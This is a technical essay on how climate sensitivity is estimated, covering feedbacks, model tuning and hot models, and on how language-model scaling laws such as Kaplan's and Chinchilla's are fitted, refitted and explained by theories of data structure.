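Sensitivity is a ratio with the net feedback in the denominator, so an error in the feedback has a larger effect the closer the denominator is to zero. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, worked out the consequences by writing it as

sensitivity = 1.2 / (1 − f)

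Here f is the fraction of the Planck response that the other feedbacks cancel. The IPCC's values give f = 2.06/3.22 = 0.64. Roe and Baker used 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, which was typical of climate models at the time.

An f of 0.65 gives a sensitivity of 3.4 K. Lowering f by one standard deviation, to 0.52, gives 2.5 K, and raising it by one standard deviation, to 0.78, gives 5.5 K. Equal errors in f therefore lower the sensitivity by 0.9 K or raise it by about 2 K. At two standard deviations above the centre, the formula gives 13 K. The IPCC's figures for individual feedbacks show the same asymmetry. The very likely range of the net feedback is 0.51 to 1.81 (leaving out the minus sign), and dividing 3.93 by these limits gives sensitivities of 7.7 and 2.2 K.

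Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of clouds and other processes would hardly narrow the range. In their formula, cutting the standard deviation of f from 0.20 to 0.13 leaves the probability of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8 K almost unchanged, at just under a fifth. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable*, replied that this conclusion came from an unusual definition of uncertainty. They found that, with standard definitions, reducing the spread in the feedbacks reduces the spread in sensitivity almost in proportion. The formula supports them, since halving the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.065 shrinks the range from 2.5–5.5 K to 2.9–4.2 K, which is still lopsided but less than half as wide.

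### A range that held for forty years

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences under the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the few climate models then available and estimated the sensitivity at 3 K, give or take 1.5 K. The IPCC's 2013 report still gave the same range, 1.5 to 4.5 K.

Computing power grew enormously in those decades, but the cells of global models remained far too coarse for individual clouds, and modelling groups kept choosing different parametrisations. Measured warming didn't settle the matter either. In principle it offers a way around the models, because λ is the forcing so far, minus the energy imbalance, divided by the warming so far. (The energy imbalance is the heat Earth takes in minus the heat it gives off, and about nine-tenths of it goes into the ocean.) Forster and colleagues put the human forcing from 1750 to 2019 at 2.72 watts per square metre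 and the imbalance in 2006–2018 at 0.79. With a warming of roughly 1.2 K,

λ ≈ (2.72 − 0.79) / 1.2 ≈ 1.6, which gives a sensitivity of 3.93 / 1.6 ≈ 2.4 K

But the forcing could be from 1.96 to 3.48, mostly because no one knows precisely how much sunlight is reflected by aerosols (fine particles, largely from burning fuel) and the clouds they alter. A low forcing would raise the estimate of 2.4 K to 4.0 K, and a high one would lower it to 1.8 K. The method also assumes that feedbacks will stay as they were over the past century. The IPCC expects them to amplify warming more in the coming decades, as the geographical pattern of warming changes and clouds respond, so the historical record can rule out very low sensitivities but not high ones.

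Past climates help limit how high the climate sensitivity could be. At the Last Glacial Maximum, about 20,000 years ago, CO2 was lower and ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. If the sensitivity were very high, Earth should have been colder at that time than evidence from sediments and ice indicates. One weakness of this evidence is that feedbacks in a cold world may differ from those in a warm one. The IPCC judges with medium confidence that feedbacks amplified temperature changes less in the cold periods of the ice-age cycles than in the warm ones.

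Steven Sherwood and 24 co-authors (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, used Bayesian statistics to combine evidence from individual feedbacks, the historical record and past climates. Independent evidence combines by multiplication, so if each of two kinds makes 5 K a third as probable as 3 K, together they make it a ninth as probable. The researchers found that a sensitivity below 2 K was hard to reconcile with any of the three kinds of evidence, and that the cooling at the Last Glacial Maximum counted strongly against values above 4.5 K. Their summary, republished by Skeptical Science, gives a likely range (about two-thirds probability) of 2.6 to 4.1 K and a 6 to 18 percent chance of more than 4.5 K.

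The IPCC used a similar approach a year later and found a likely range of 2.5 to 4 K and a very likely range of 2 to 5 K. Some critics reject the method. *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research* (2025), a post on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, treats the narrowing as only a claim, though it acknowledges that Sherwood's study has been exceptionally influential. The narrower range depends on how independent the three kinds of evidence are. If they shared an error, for instance in the forcing from CO2, combining them as if they were independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

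### Tuning a model to the climate it should predict

Suppose a model's clouds reflect 1 watt per square metre too little sunlight, which is less than half a percent of what Earth absorbs. With a net feedback of 1.16 watts per square metre per kelvin, the model would drift to about 0.9 K too warm, an error nearly as large as all the warming since the nineteenth century. The physics in the code can't prevent this, because the thresholds and rates in the cloud formulas are uncertain by much more than half a percent, so modellers adjust those values.

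In *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017) regard this tuning as essential and admit that modellers have probably not publicised it enough. Most of the modelling groups they surveyed prioritised the balance of radiation and reached it by adjusting numbers in the cloud formulas.

Tuning a model to past warming constrains how much it warms when CO2 rises, which tuning to present-day radiation does not. An intermediate version of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's model had a sensitivity of around 7 K because of its low tropical clouds. *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2* reports that the developers did not think such a model could match the observed warming, so they changed it. The final version has a sensitivity of 2.77 K. With the IPCC's forcing, that corresponds to a change in the net feedback from about 0.6 to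 1.4, which is nearly as large as the IPCC's whole range for clouds. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) describe the procedure openly in *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* and point out that no model's agreement with past warming is a purely empirical result, since modellers know the desired answer in advance.

Judith Curry (2016) argues that climate models differ by a factor of two in sensitivity yet all reproduce the warming of the twentieth century, which makes her suspect tuning. A model with high sensitivity can match the record if its aerosols reflect more sunlight. *Climate modelers open up their black boxes to scrutiny* (2016) quotes modellers who had already conceded that a model unable to reproduce the century's warming would probably go unpublished. They conclude that this test "has effectively lost its purpose as a model quality measure".

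A climate scientist answered on RealClimate, a blog by climate researchers, that most groups do not precisely tune their models to past warming or to a chosen sensitivity. He thought modellers were probably justified in rejecting a sensitivity of 7 K, which other evidence rules out, but not in aiming for a particular value within the accepted range. He also wanted modelling groups to explain more clearly what they do.

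Both sides are partly right, but about different results. The Hamburg model's climate sensitivity of 2.77 K is partly a fit to the temperature record, so it isn't a result from first principles. The forcing, the Planck response and most of the water vapour feedback don't depend on the adjusted cloud formulas, so tuning barely changes them. For example, tuning can't make the model warm the stratosphere when CO2 rises. The IPCC doesn't obtain its 3 K by averaging the sensitivities of tuned models, but it does use models to estimate several feedbacks, so tuning still has some influence on its estimate.

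### The hot models

The newest models at the time of the IPCC's 2021 assessment belonged to CMIP6, the sixth phase of a project in which groups around the world run the same experiments on their models. In about 20 percent of these models, doubling CO2 causes 5 K or more of warming, as climate scientist Zeke Hausfather explains in Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*.

Some of these models became too sensitive because their clouds had become more realistic. Clouds over the Southern Ocean contain a mixture of ice and water droplets that stay liquid below freezing. Many older models had too much ice, which turned into liquid as the climate warmed. Liquid clouds are brighter because they consist of many small droplets, so the change reflected more sunlight and reduced the warming. Newer models start with more liquid, in line with satellite observations, so they have less ice to convert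 and this effect is weaker. The average cloud feedback rose from 0.41 in the previous generation to 0.49. In some models, the excess ice had apparently been offsetting other errors, which were exposed when the ice was corrected.

Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, expect models to converge as they become more realistic, but note that a single improvement can make a model more sensitive in the meantime. They advise against using the plain average of all models as the main projection. The IPCC had already stopped doing so for global temperature and instead combined model results with observations to produce what it called assessed warming, as the same researchers describe in Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models*. Many studies of local impacts can't easily do the same, because they need data on daily rainfall or heat extremes that only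 the individual models supply.

The IPCC found that some of the most sensitive models match recent warming and past climates less well than models inside its very likely range. It still considered them useful for studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes, and *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024), from New Zealand's Deep South Challenge, defends them on similar grounds. Using them this way is reasonable as long as no one treats the share of highly sensitive models as a probability, since that share depends on how many groups made certain choices about clouds, not on how likely those choices are to be correct.

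### Evidence from the energy imbalance

Since 2001, satellites have measured Earth's incoming and outgoing radiation closely enough to provide another check. Forster and colleagues estimated that the energy imbalance rose from 0.50 watts per square metre in 1971–2006 to 0.79 in 2006–2018. The ten-year average reached a record in 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *How a record high energy imbalance is driving global warming* (2026).

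Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, compared the satellite record for 2001 to 2023 with climate models. Over that period Earth absorbed more sunlight and emitted more infrared, but the rise in infrared was too small to offset the rise in absorbed sunlight. Models with low sensitivity failed to reproduce the trend in the imbalance, and did worst on these two components. This counts against the low end of the sensitivity range, and modellers have had less opportunity to tune to this trend than to surface temperature.

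The result depends on why Earth became darker. If warming reduced cloud cover, that would indicate a strong feedback, but cleaner air also dims clouds because it contains fewer aerosols, and natural variation can shift clouds for a decade or more. Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* reports a 2026 study in which models generally underestimated the growth of the imbalance. The study's lead author, Seiji Yukimoto, suspects the cause is how models represent the effect of aerosols on clouds. If he is right, part of the mismatch that Myhre and colleagues found may have little to do with sensitivity.

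Other work from 2026 changes the central estimate of climate sensitivity little. Skeie (2026) inferred sensitivity from surface temperature and ocean heat, and found that adding the record-warm years 2023 and 2024 made little difference. The Substack author justdean reports that a 2026 paper by Cooper and colleagues lowers the central value to about 2.8 K by correcting for the geographical pattern of warming.

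### How much of the 3 K is derived

Strictly, physicists derive only the 1.2 K that comes from the forcing and the Planck response, or 40 percent of the central estimate of 3 K. Water vapour and the lapse rate raise the figure to 2.0 K, about two-thirds of the estimate. This step assumes that relative humidity stays nearly constant, which models and satellite data support but which does not follow from a physical law. Most of the step can still fairly be called derived, because no one fitted it to the warming it helps to predict. The last kelvin, from snow, ice and clouds, rests mainly on measurement, as does the IPCC's choice of 3 K over the 3.4 K that the individual feedbacks give.

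These shares depend partly on the order in which the feedbacks are added, because feedbacks amplify one another. The same cloud feedback adds 0.2 K if it is included straight after the Planck response, but 0.9 K if it is included after water vapour, snow and ice.

The uncertainty is divided much less evenly than the warming between the derived and measured parts. With the forcing at its central value, the ranges for the Planck response, water vapour and lapse rate give a derived warming of about 1.8 to 2.4 K, around a central value of 2 K. Clouds account for more than half of the variance in the net feedback. The IPCC's very likely range for the total warming is 2 to 5 K, so the measured part could add almost nothing to the derived 2 K or more than double it.

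## How scaling laws are fitted to training runs

To make a scaling law for a language model, researchers choose a formula, usually with five unknown numbers, and set all five from the results of training runs. Unlike a warming projection, the scaling law has no part derived from physical law. Its forecast therefore depends on which runs the researchers did, which formula they chose and how carefully they fitted it.

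### Training many small models

The data for a fit come from an expensive experiment in which a team trains models of many sizes on different amounts of the same kind of text and records the loss each model reaches.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues described an early version of these experiments, run at the Chinese company Baidu on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each dataset and cut it into subsets, each roughly twice as large as the one before. For each subset, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on data held back from training. The work took about 50 years of processor time.

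Hestness and colleagues found that in all four areas the error fell as a power law in the amount of data. Theory at the time mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones lay between 0.07 and 0.35. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the data cuts the error by 29 percent, while the 0.128 measured for translation cuts it by less than 9 percent. Better architectures lowered the coefficient but left the exponent about the same. They concluded that researchers would have to measure exponents, because no theory could predict them.

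### Kaplan's power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When only one resource held a model back, its loss followed one of three power laws:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations (a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second). Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. The formulas have no term for irreducible loss, so the predicted loss approaches zero as scale grows. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curves must flatten before reaching zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in data covering eight orders of magnitude in compute.

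Developers most wanted to know how to use a larger compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73, which leaves the number of training tokens to grow as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers mostly followed this rule. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

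### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) gave different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best model size in three ways.

In its first method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained each size of model for four lengths of time and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute. In its second, it fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small cannot learn enough, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text, so the loss plotted against size forms a valley. The paper fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size. These two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for the growth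 of the best size with compute, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. An exponent of 0.50 means that with ten times the compute, the model and the amount of text should each grow about 3.2 times.

The third method was to fit a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from its limited number of training tokens. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

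To find these values, Hoffmann and colleagues measured the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses for each run. They penalised it with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of very small differences but only in proportion to larger ones, so that a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. An optimiser then adjusted the five numbers step by step to reduce the total penalty. An optimiser can get stuck at values that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall, so they started it from 4,500 different combinations of values and kept the best result.

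The formula also gives the best model size. Training takes about 6ND operations, so for a fixed budget C the number of tokens is D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown, and the loss is lowest where

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Solving for N shows that the best size grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues got a = 0.46 this way. If α and β are equal, a is exactly 0.5 and the best number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues calculate in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that with exponents of about 0.35, B would have to be 2.85 times A to give 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio became a common rule of thumb because the DeepMind team used it for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model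 four times as large trained with the same compute.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two laws directly by training a model close to the size each one recommends for a budget of 10²¹ operations. Kaplan's law recommends 4.68 billion parameters, and the first Chinchilla method recommends 2.86 billion. The smaller model reached the lower loss.

DeepMind's researchers attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues mainly to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, over about 130 billion tokens. When they measured a model's loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still too high, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

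Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested such explanations by copying Kaplan's set-up and then removing the differences one at a time. Their copy gave an exponent near 0.88, the value Kaplan's own runs gave before an adjustment for batch size brought it to 0.73. Three corrections then lowered it:

| Change to the set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
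|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's set-up | about 0.88 |
| Counting the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.70 |
| Correcting the warmup | 0.60 |
| Tuning the optimiser's settings | 0.52 |

Warmup is the start of a run, when the learning rate rises from zero. In Kaplan's runs, it lasted about 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters needs only 1.4 billion tokens, so its training would end before the warmup did. Porian and colleagues reached an exponent of 0.52 without lowering the learning rate after warmup, so the learning rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues blamed is probably not the main cause.

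*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) puts more weight on how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, because the power laws looked cleaner without them. This omission hardly matters for a large model, but the table can contain most of a small model's parameters.

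Two of Kaplan's model shapes illustrate the effect of leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. A model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million parameters without embeddings and 6.8 million with them. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has 1.47 billion without embeddings and 1.55 billion with them. From the first model to the second, the full count grows about 230-fold, but Kaplan's count grows about 3,750-fold. Using Kaplan's count therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

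To measure the effect, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's size range and analysed them with Kaplan's way of counting. The result was close to Kaplan's 0.73. The two accounts overlap only partly, because counting the last layer's compute explains about half of the drop that Porian and colleagues found, and training settings explain the rest. In both accounts, the cause is how Kaplan and colleagues ran the experiment and counted its results, and their power laws looked clean despite it.

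### The Chinchilla formula refitted

The formula from the third Chinchilla method recommended about 70 tokens per parameter at the scale of the Chinchilla model, while the other two methods supported the 20 that the team used. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues from the research organisation Epoch AI refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original data, so they extracted it from a figure in the Chinchilla paper, reading the size and compute of each run from the position of its dot and the loss from its colour. This gave them losses accurate to about 0.01 for 245 runs, of which they left out five outliers.

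The authors of the original paper had left more precise coefficients in comments in its source file. With these, the two formulas are

Original: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Refit: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The refit matches the extracted data significantly better. It gives an exponent a of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the first two methods.

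Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes for the poor original fit. The first was that β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term 13 percent too large at 10¹¹ tokens. The second was that Hoffmann's team had averaged the penalty over all the runs instead of adding it up, which made the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped before it reached the best values. One of that team's lead authors confirmed this.

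The same fault explains why the original paper gave a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for a. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and their own range was roughly 50 times as wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated their analysis with a different extraction method and found a range about 0.045 wide around a central value of 0.50. Both checks were consistent with the advice to scale models and data equally, but not with the precision the original paper claimed.

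### Where the two fits part

For Chinchilla itself, with N = 7 × 10¹⁰ and D = 1.4 × 10¹², the formulas give

Original: 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.92

Refit: 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97

(The rounded coefficients in the original paper give 1.94.) The next table compares the formulas at this point, at a smaller point inside the range of the data, and at a point with 100 times as many parameters and tokens. The last column uses the values Besiroglu and colleagues obtained when they kept the five outliers.

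| Parameters and tokens | Original fit | Refit | Refit with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| 7 trillion, 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 | 1.91 |

At the smallest scale the formulas agree because the refit's irreducible loss is 0.12 higher than the original's and its data term is 0.12 lower. As the model and the text grow, the data terms of both formulas shrink towards zero, but the difference in irreducible loss remains. At the largest scale the original formula gives a loss of 1.75. If the refit is right, no model could reach that loss on this text, because the irreducible loss is 1.82.

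The outliers are five runs that used very little text for the size of the model, fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Including just these five raises the estimated irreducible loss to 1.89 and the forecast for the largest model by 0.06.

The gap appears as soon as the forecast goes beyond the data. Chinchilla had more than four times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and was trained on nearly three times as many tokens as the longest run. Part of the disagreement here comes from a mistake, but forecasts could still disagree even with a perfect optimiser. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four sets of training runs, including the extracted Chinchilla data. For each set, they applied the standard procedure and then searched for other values of the five numbers that fitted the runs at least as well. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times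 the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

Some of that spread exists because the standard procedure doesn't find the best fit. Its penalty was 2 to 180 percent above the minimum, and many different curves can fit the data that closely. But in an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1 percent of the minimum penalty that still differed 75-fold in compute. These factors compare the most extreme fits, so typical fits differ less. The factors are also large because the curves are nearly flat at that scale, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

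### A formula chosen for its shape

All these fits assume that the formula is correct. Hoffmann and colleagues justified its three terms by splitting the loss into the loss of an ideal predictor, the loss added by limited model size and the loss added by limited training. This division is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the last two parts are power laws or that they simply add up. Theory for much simpler cases suggested exponents of about 1/2 for both, well above the fitted 0.34 and 0.28.

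The data do not determine the exponents either. *Neural Scaling Universality*, which argues that the exponents are fixed, reports a good fit to the same Chinchilla runs with both exponents set to 1/3, after excluding runs with too little training. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in the relation between compute and the lowest loss, which their formula leaves out. Because of this bend, extrapolating from small models gave different results than extrapolating from large ones.

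*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) lists three ways the formula must fail outside the conditions it was fitted in. First, the loss it predicts has no upper limit. A model that has learned nothing and gives each of 32,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of ln(32,000), or 10.4, but the original Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 59 for a model with a billion parameters trained on only 1,000 tokens. Second, the predicted loss always falls as the model grows, although a model that is very large for its data can memorise the examples and do worse on new text. Third, the formula has only one number for data, so it cannot distinguish a trillion different tokens from 100 billion tokens read ten times.

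Their replacement is

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c · N^γ/D^δ

Here L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, T is the number of training tokens counting repeats, D is the number without repeats, and a is now a coefficient. The last part of h is an overfitting term, which grows with the size of the model and shrinks as D rises. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is almost equal to h, and the formula behaves much like Chinchilla's as long as the overfitting term is negligible. When h is large, the loss levels off at L₀.

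Bryant and Liu tested their formula and five others on nine sets of runs. In each set they held back either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data, and fitted the formulas to the rest. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. On the Chinchilla runs with the most compute, its typical error was 0.8 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the Chinchilla formula. It did worse than the Chinchilla formula at predicting the highest-compute runs in a set of small models trained on children's stories. Bryant and Liu ran these tests themselves and held back only about a tenth of the runs in most cases, so the tests provide little evidence about forecasts at 100 times the scale.

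The replacement is also a choice. Bryant and Liu wrote down how the loss should behave when each quantity is very small or very large, and looked for a simple expression that satisfies these conditions. Other expressions satisfy them too. The alternative from Videau and colleagues keeps the Chinchilla terms but raises their sum to a further fitted power:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

When γ = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On one large collection of runs, the two formulas predicted the most distant runs about equally well when the fit used a full grid of model and data sizes. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the grid, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large. The choice of formula thus matters more when the runs cover the combinations of model and data size poorly.

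### Current advice on fitting

Much of the current advice concerns the runs themselves. It might seem sensible to train every small model at the 20 tokens per parameter planned for the large one. But then D = 20N, and the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/20^β)/N^β

If every run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters and α and β are nearly equal, the last two terms merge into one, and the data determine only their sum. Many combinations of A and B then fit equally well but give different forecasts for any other ratio. The remedy is to vary the ratio across runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) analyses this problem for both Kaplan's formula and Chinchilla's.

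The work on Kaplan's law also recommends counting all parameters and all compute, keeping the warmup short relative to the run, and tuning the training settings for each model size. Researchers who lower the learning rate over a run should match the schedule to the run's length. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25 percent longer than the run clearly raised the loss.

Fitting parabolas to the loss valleys can also misplace the best model size, because real valleys aren't parabolas. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that this can happen when the tested sizes spread widely or sit to one side of the best one, or when α and β differ. They prefer to fit the whole formula with a more reliable search. It covers only the exponents α and β instead of all five parameters, because ordinary least squares finds E, A and B once the exponents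 are given. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that this shortcut doesn't work directly with the standard Huber penalty on logarithms, which in their experience extrapolates better.

Whatever the method, researchers should run the optimiser until it converges, including when they estimate uncertainty, and publish the coefficients with enough digits for others to use. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of forecasts from all fits that are nearly as good as the best one, instead of a single curve. Their program can guarantee this range for formulas with three unknown parameters, but the five-parameter Chinchilla formula still requires too much computation, so they use an ordinary search that may understate the range.

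A fitted law also applies only to the kind of model and training that produced its data. Bryant and Liu advise researchers to refit the formula whenever they change the architecture, the text or the training method, because any of these can change the fitted numbers. A developer who improves the training method between the small runs and the large one is using a law fitted to a different method, and can't calculate the size of the correction from the formula.

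## Theories that trace scaling laws to the structure of the data

A theory could help researchers choose between scaling laws that fit the same training runs equally well. To do so, it would have to explain why the reducible loss follows a power law, predict the exponent without fitting it to those runs, and show the range over which the law holds. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, counted at least three competing explanations. Several of the best-developed theories attribute the power law to the structure of the data.

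The exponents of 1/2 and 1 that older theories predicted come from classical statistics. The typical error in estimating a coin's probability of heads from n tosses shrinks as 1/√n, an exponent of 1/2. The reducible part of the logarithmic loss grows with the square of that error, so it shrinks as 1/n, an exponent of 1. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) points out that almost any model with a fixed number of parameters behaves like this once it has more data than parameters. Hutter conjectures that exponents as small as Kaplan's 0.095 for data require data of unbounded complexity, where there is always something left to learn.

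The classical exponent of 1 appears in neural networks under some conditions. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) trained small networks of about 1,000 parameters on growing amounts of data. For every architecture and dataset they tried, the loss approached its final value as 1/D, where D is the amount of data. They call this regime variance-limited, because the remaining error comes from chance differences between training sets, which average out. Exponents are small in what they call the resolution-limited regime, where either data or parameters are scarce and adding more of the scarce resource lets the model capture finer detail. Both kinds of scaling can occur in the same system, and *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains that the scarce resource then has the small exponent while the plentiful one has an exponent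 of 1. Developers work mostly in the resolution-limited regime, so those are the exponents a theory has to explain.

### The dimension of the data

A photograph of a face contains thousands of pixel values, but a few numbers can describe each photograph in a collection if only the angle of the head and the direction of the light vary. The intrinsic dimension of data, d, is the number of independent directions in which they vary. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that a network finds these directions and uses its parameters to divide the space they span into ever smaller regions.

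Suppose the space is a cube with d dimensions and sides of length 1, and the network divides it into N small cubes of side s, one for each parameter. Then N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d). If the network predicts a single constant value in each small cube, its error is proportional to s. Many common networks can instead fit a sloping plane in each region, which leaves only an error from curvature, proportional to s². The loss grows with the square of the error, so

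reducible loss ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

and the exponent is 4/d. In two dimensions, halving the side of each cube takes four times as many parameters and cuts the loss to a sixteenth, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. In 50 dimensions, the same improvement takes about 10¹⁵ times as many parameters, and the exponent is only 0.08. Bahri and colleagues apply a similar argument to data. The distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), which again gives an exponent of about 4/d.

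This also explains why a power law can hold over such a long range. With 50 dimensions, even a millionfold increase in parameters shrinks the side of each cube by only about a quarter, so the loss has little room to depart from a smooth trend. Sharma and Kaplan note that the trend could still break if the data is shaped like a pancake, with extra directions so thin that only very large models can resolve them. A forecaster would then see one exponent in all the available runs and a different one in later, larger runs.

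To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan generated artificial data with a random "teacher" network that had 2 to 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to reproduce its outputs. They measured d separately from the loss, using the numbers in the student's last hidden layer. For each data point, they compared the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, because these distances become more alike as the dimension rises. The measured d closely matched 4 divided by the exponent. As the theory predicted, when the teacher's output was the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six others, the exponent depended only on the six-input function, because the student could learn the two functions separately.

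Results on real data are weaker. The formula worked well for a simple network on one standard set of small images, but Sharma and Kaplan found less clear power laws on three others. Bahri and colleagues also describe the relationship on standard image datasets as less clear. For language, Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, while the measured dimension of a small GPT-2 model was at least 90. This does not contradict the theory, which allows the exponent to exceed 4/d when the function to be learned has a simple structure. But for a dimension of 90, the theory guarantees only that the exponent is at least 0.044. That bound is of little use for forecasting, because halving the reducible loss would take about 6 million times as many parameters at an exponent of 0.044, compared with about 9,000 times as many at 0.076.

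The dimension of text is also hard to measure. Sharma and Kaplan found their method less reliable above about 20 dimensions. When they applied it to the tokens of a single passage, they got a dimension of only about 7, so a single number may not describe text. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) still describes it as unclear how such theories apply to large language models.

Some researchers use the formula in reverse. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) starts from a fitted data exponent of 0.54 for models of molecules and infers a dimension of at least 7.4. That dimension may describe the molecules well, but it is not evidence for the theory, since any exponent corresponds to some dimension.

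### Learning the strongest patterns first

The dimension theory does not distinguish between important and unimportant directions in the data. Another group of theories starts from differences in the strength of these directions. These theories use linear and kernel models, which predict with a weighted sum of features. The features are fixed in advance and training changes only the weights, so mathematicians can calculate how such a model learns. A very wide neural network trained in small steps behaves in nearly the same way.

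For these models, researchers can split the data into uncorrelated patterns. In a set of images, the strongest pattern might be overall brightness, with fine textures among the weakest. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation in the features the pattern accounts for. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in descending order. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) showed how to calculate a kernel model's average error from the spectrum for any number of training examples. The model learns strong patterns from few examples and needs many more to learn weak ones.

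Suppose the ith eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). As a rough approximation, D examples are enough to learn the first D patterns. The reducible loss is then the sum of all the remaining eigenvalues, which is close to an integral:

reducible loss ∝ ∫ i^(−(1+α)) di from D to infinity = D^(−α)/α

The result is a power law with exponent α. Bahri and colleagues get the same exponent from a more careful calculation and show that it also describes how the loss falls with the number of features. They checked this with random features computed from images of handwritten digits. The spectrum was close to a power law, and its exponent predicted how the loss fell with both data and features.

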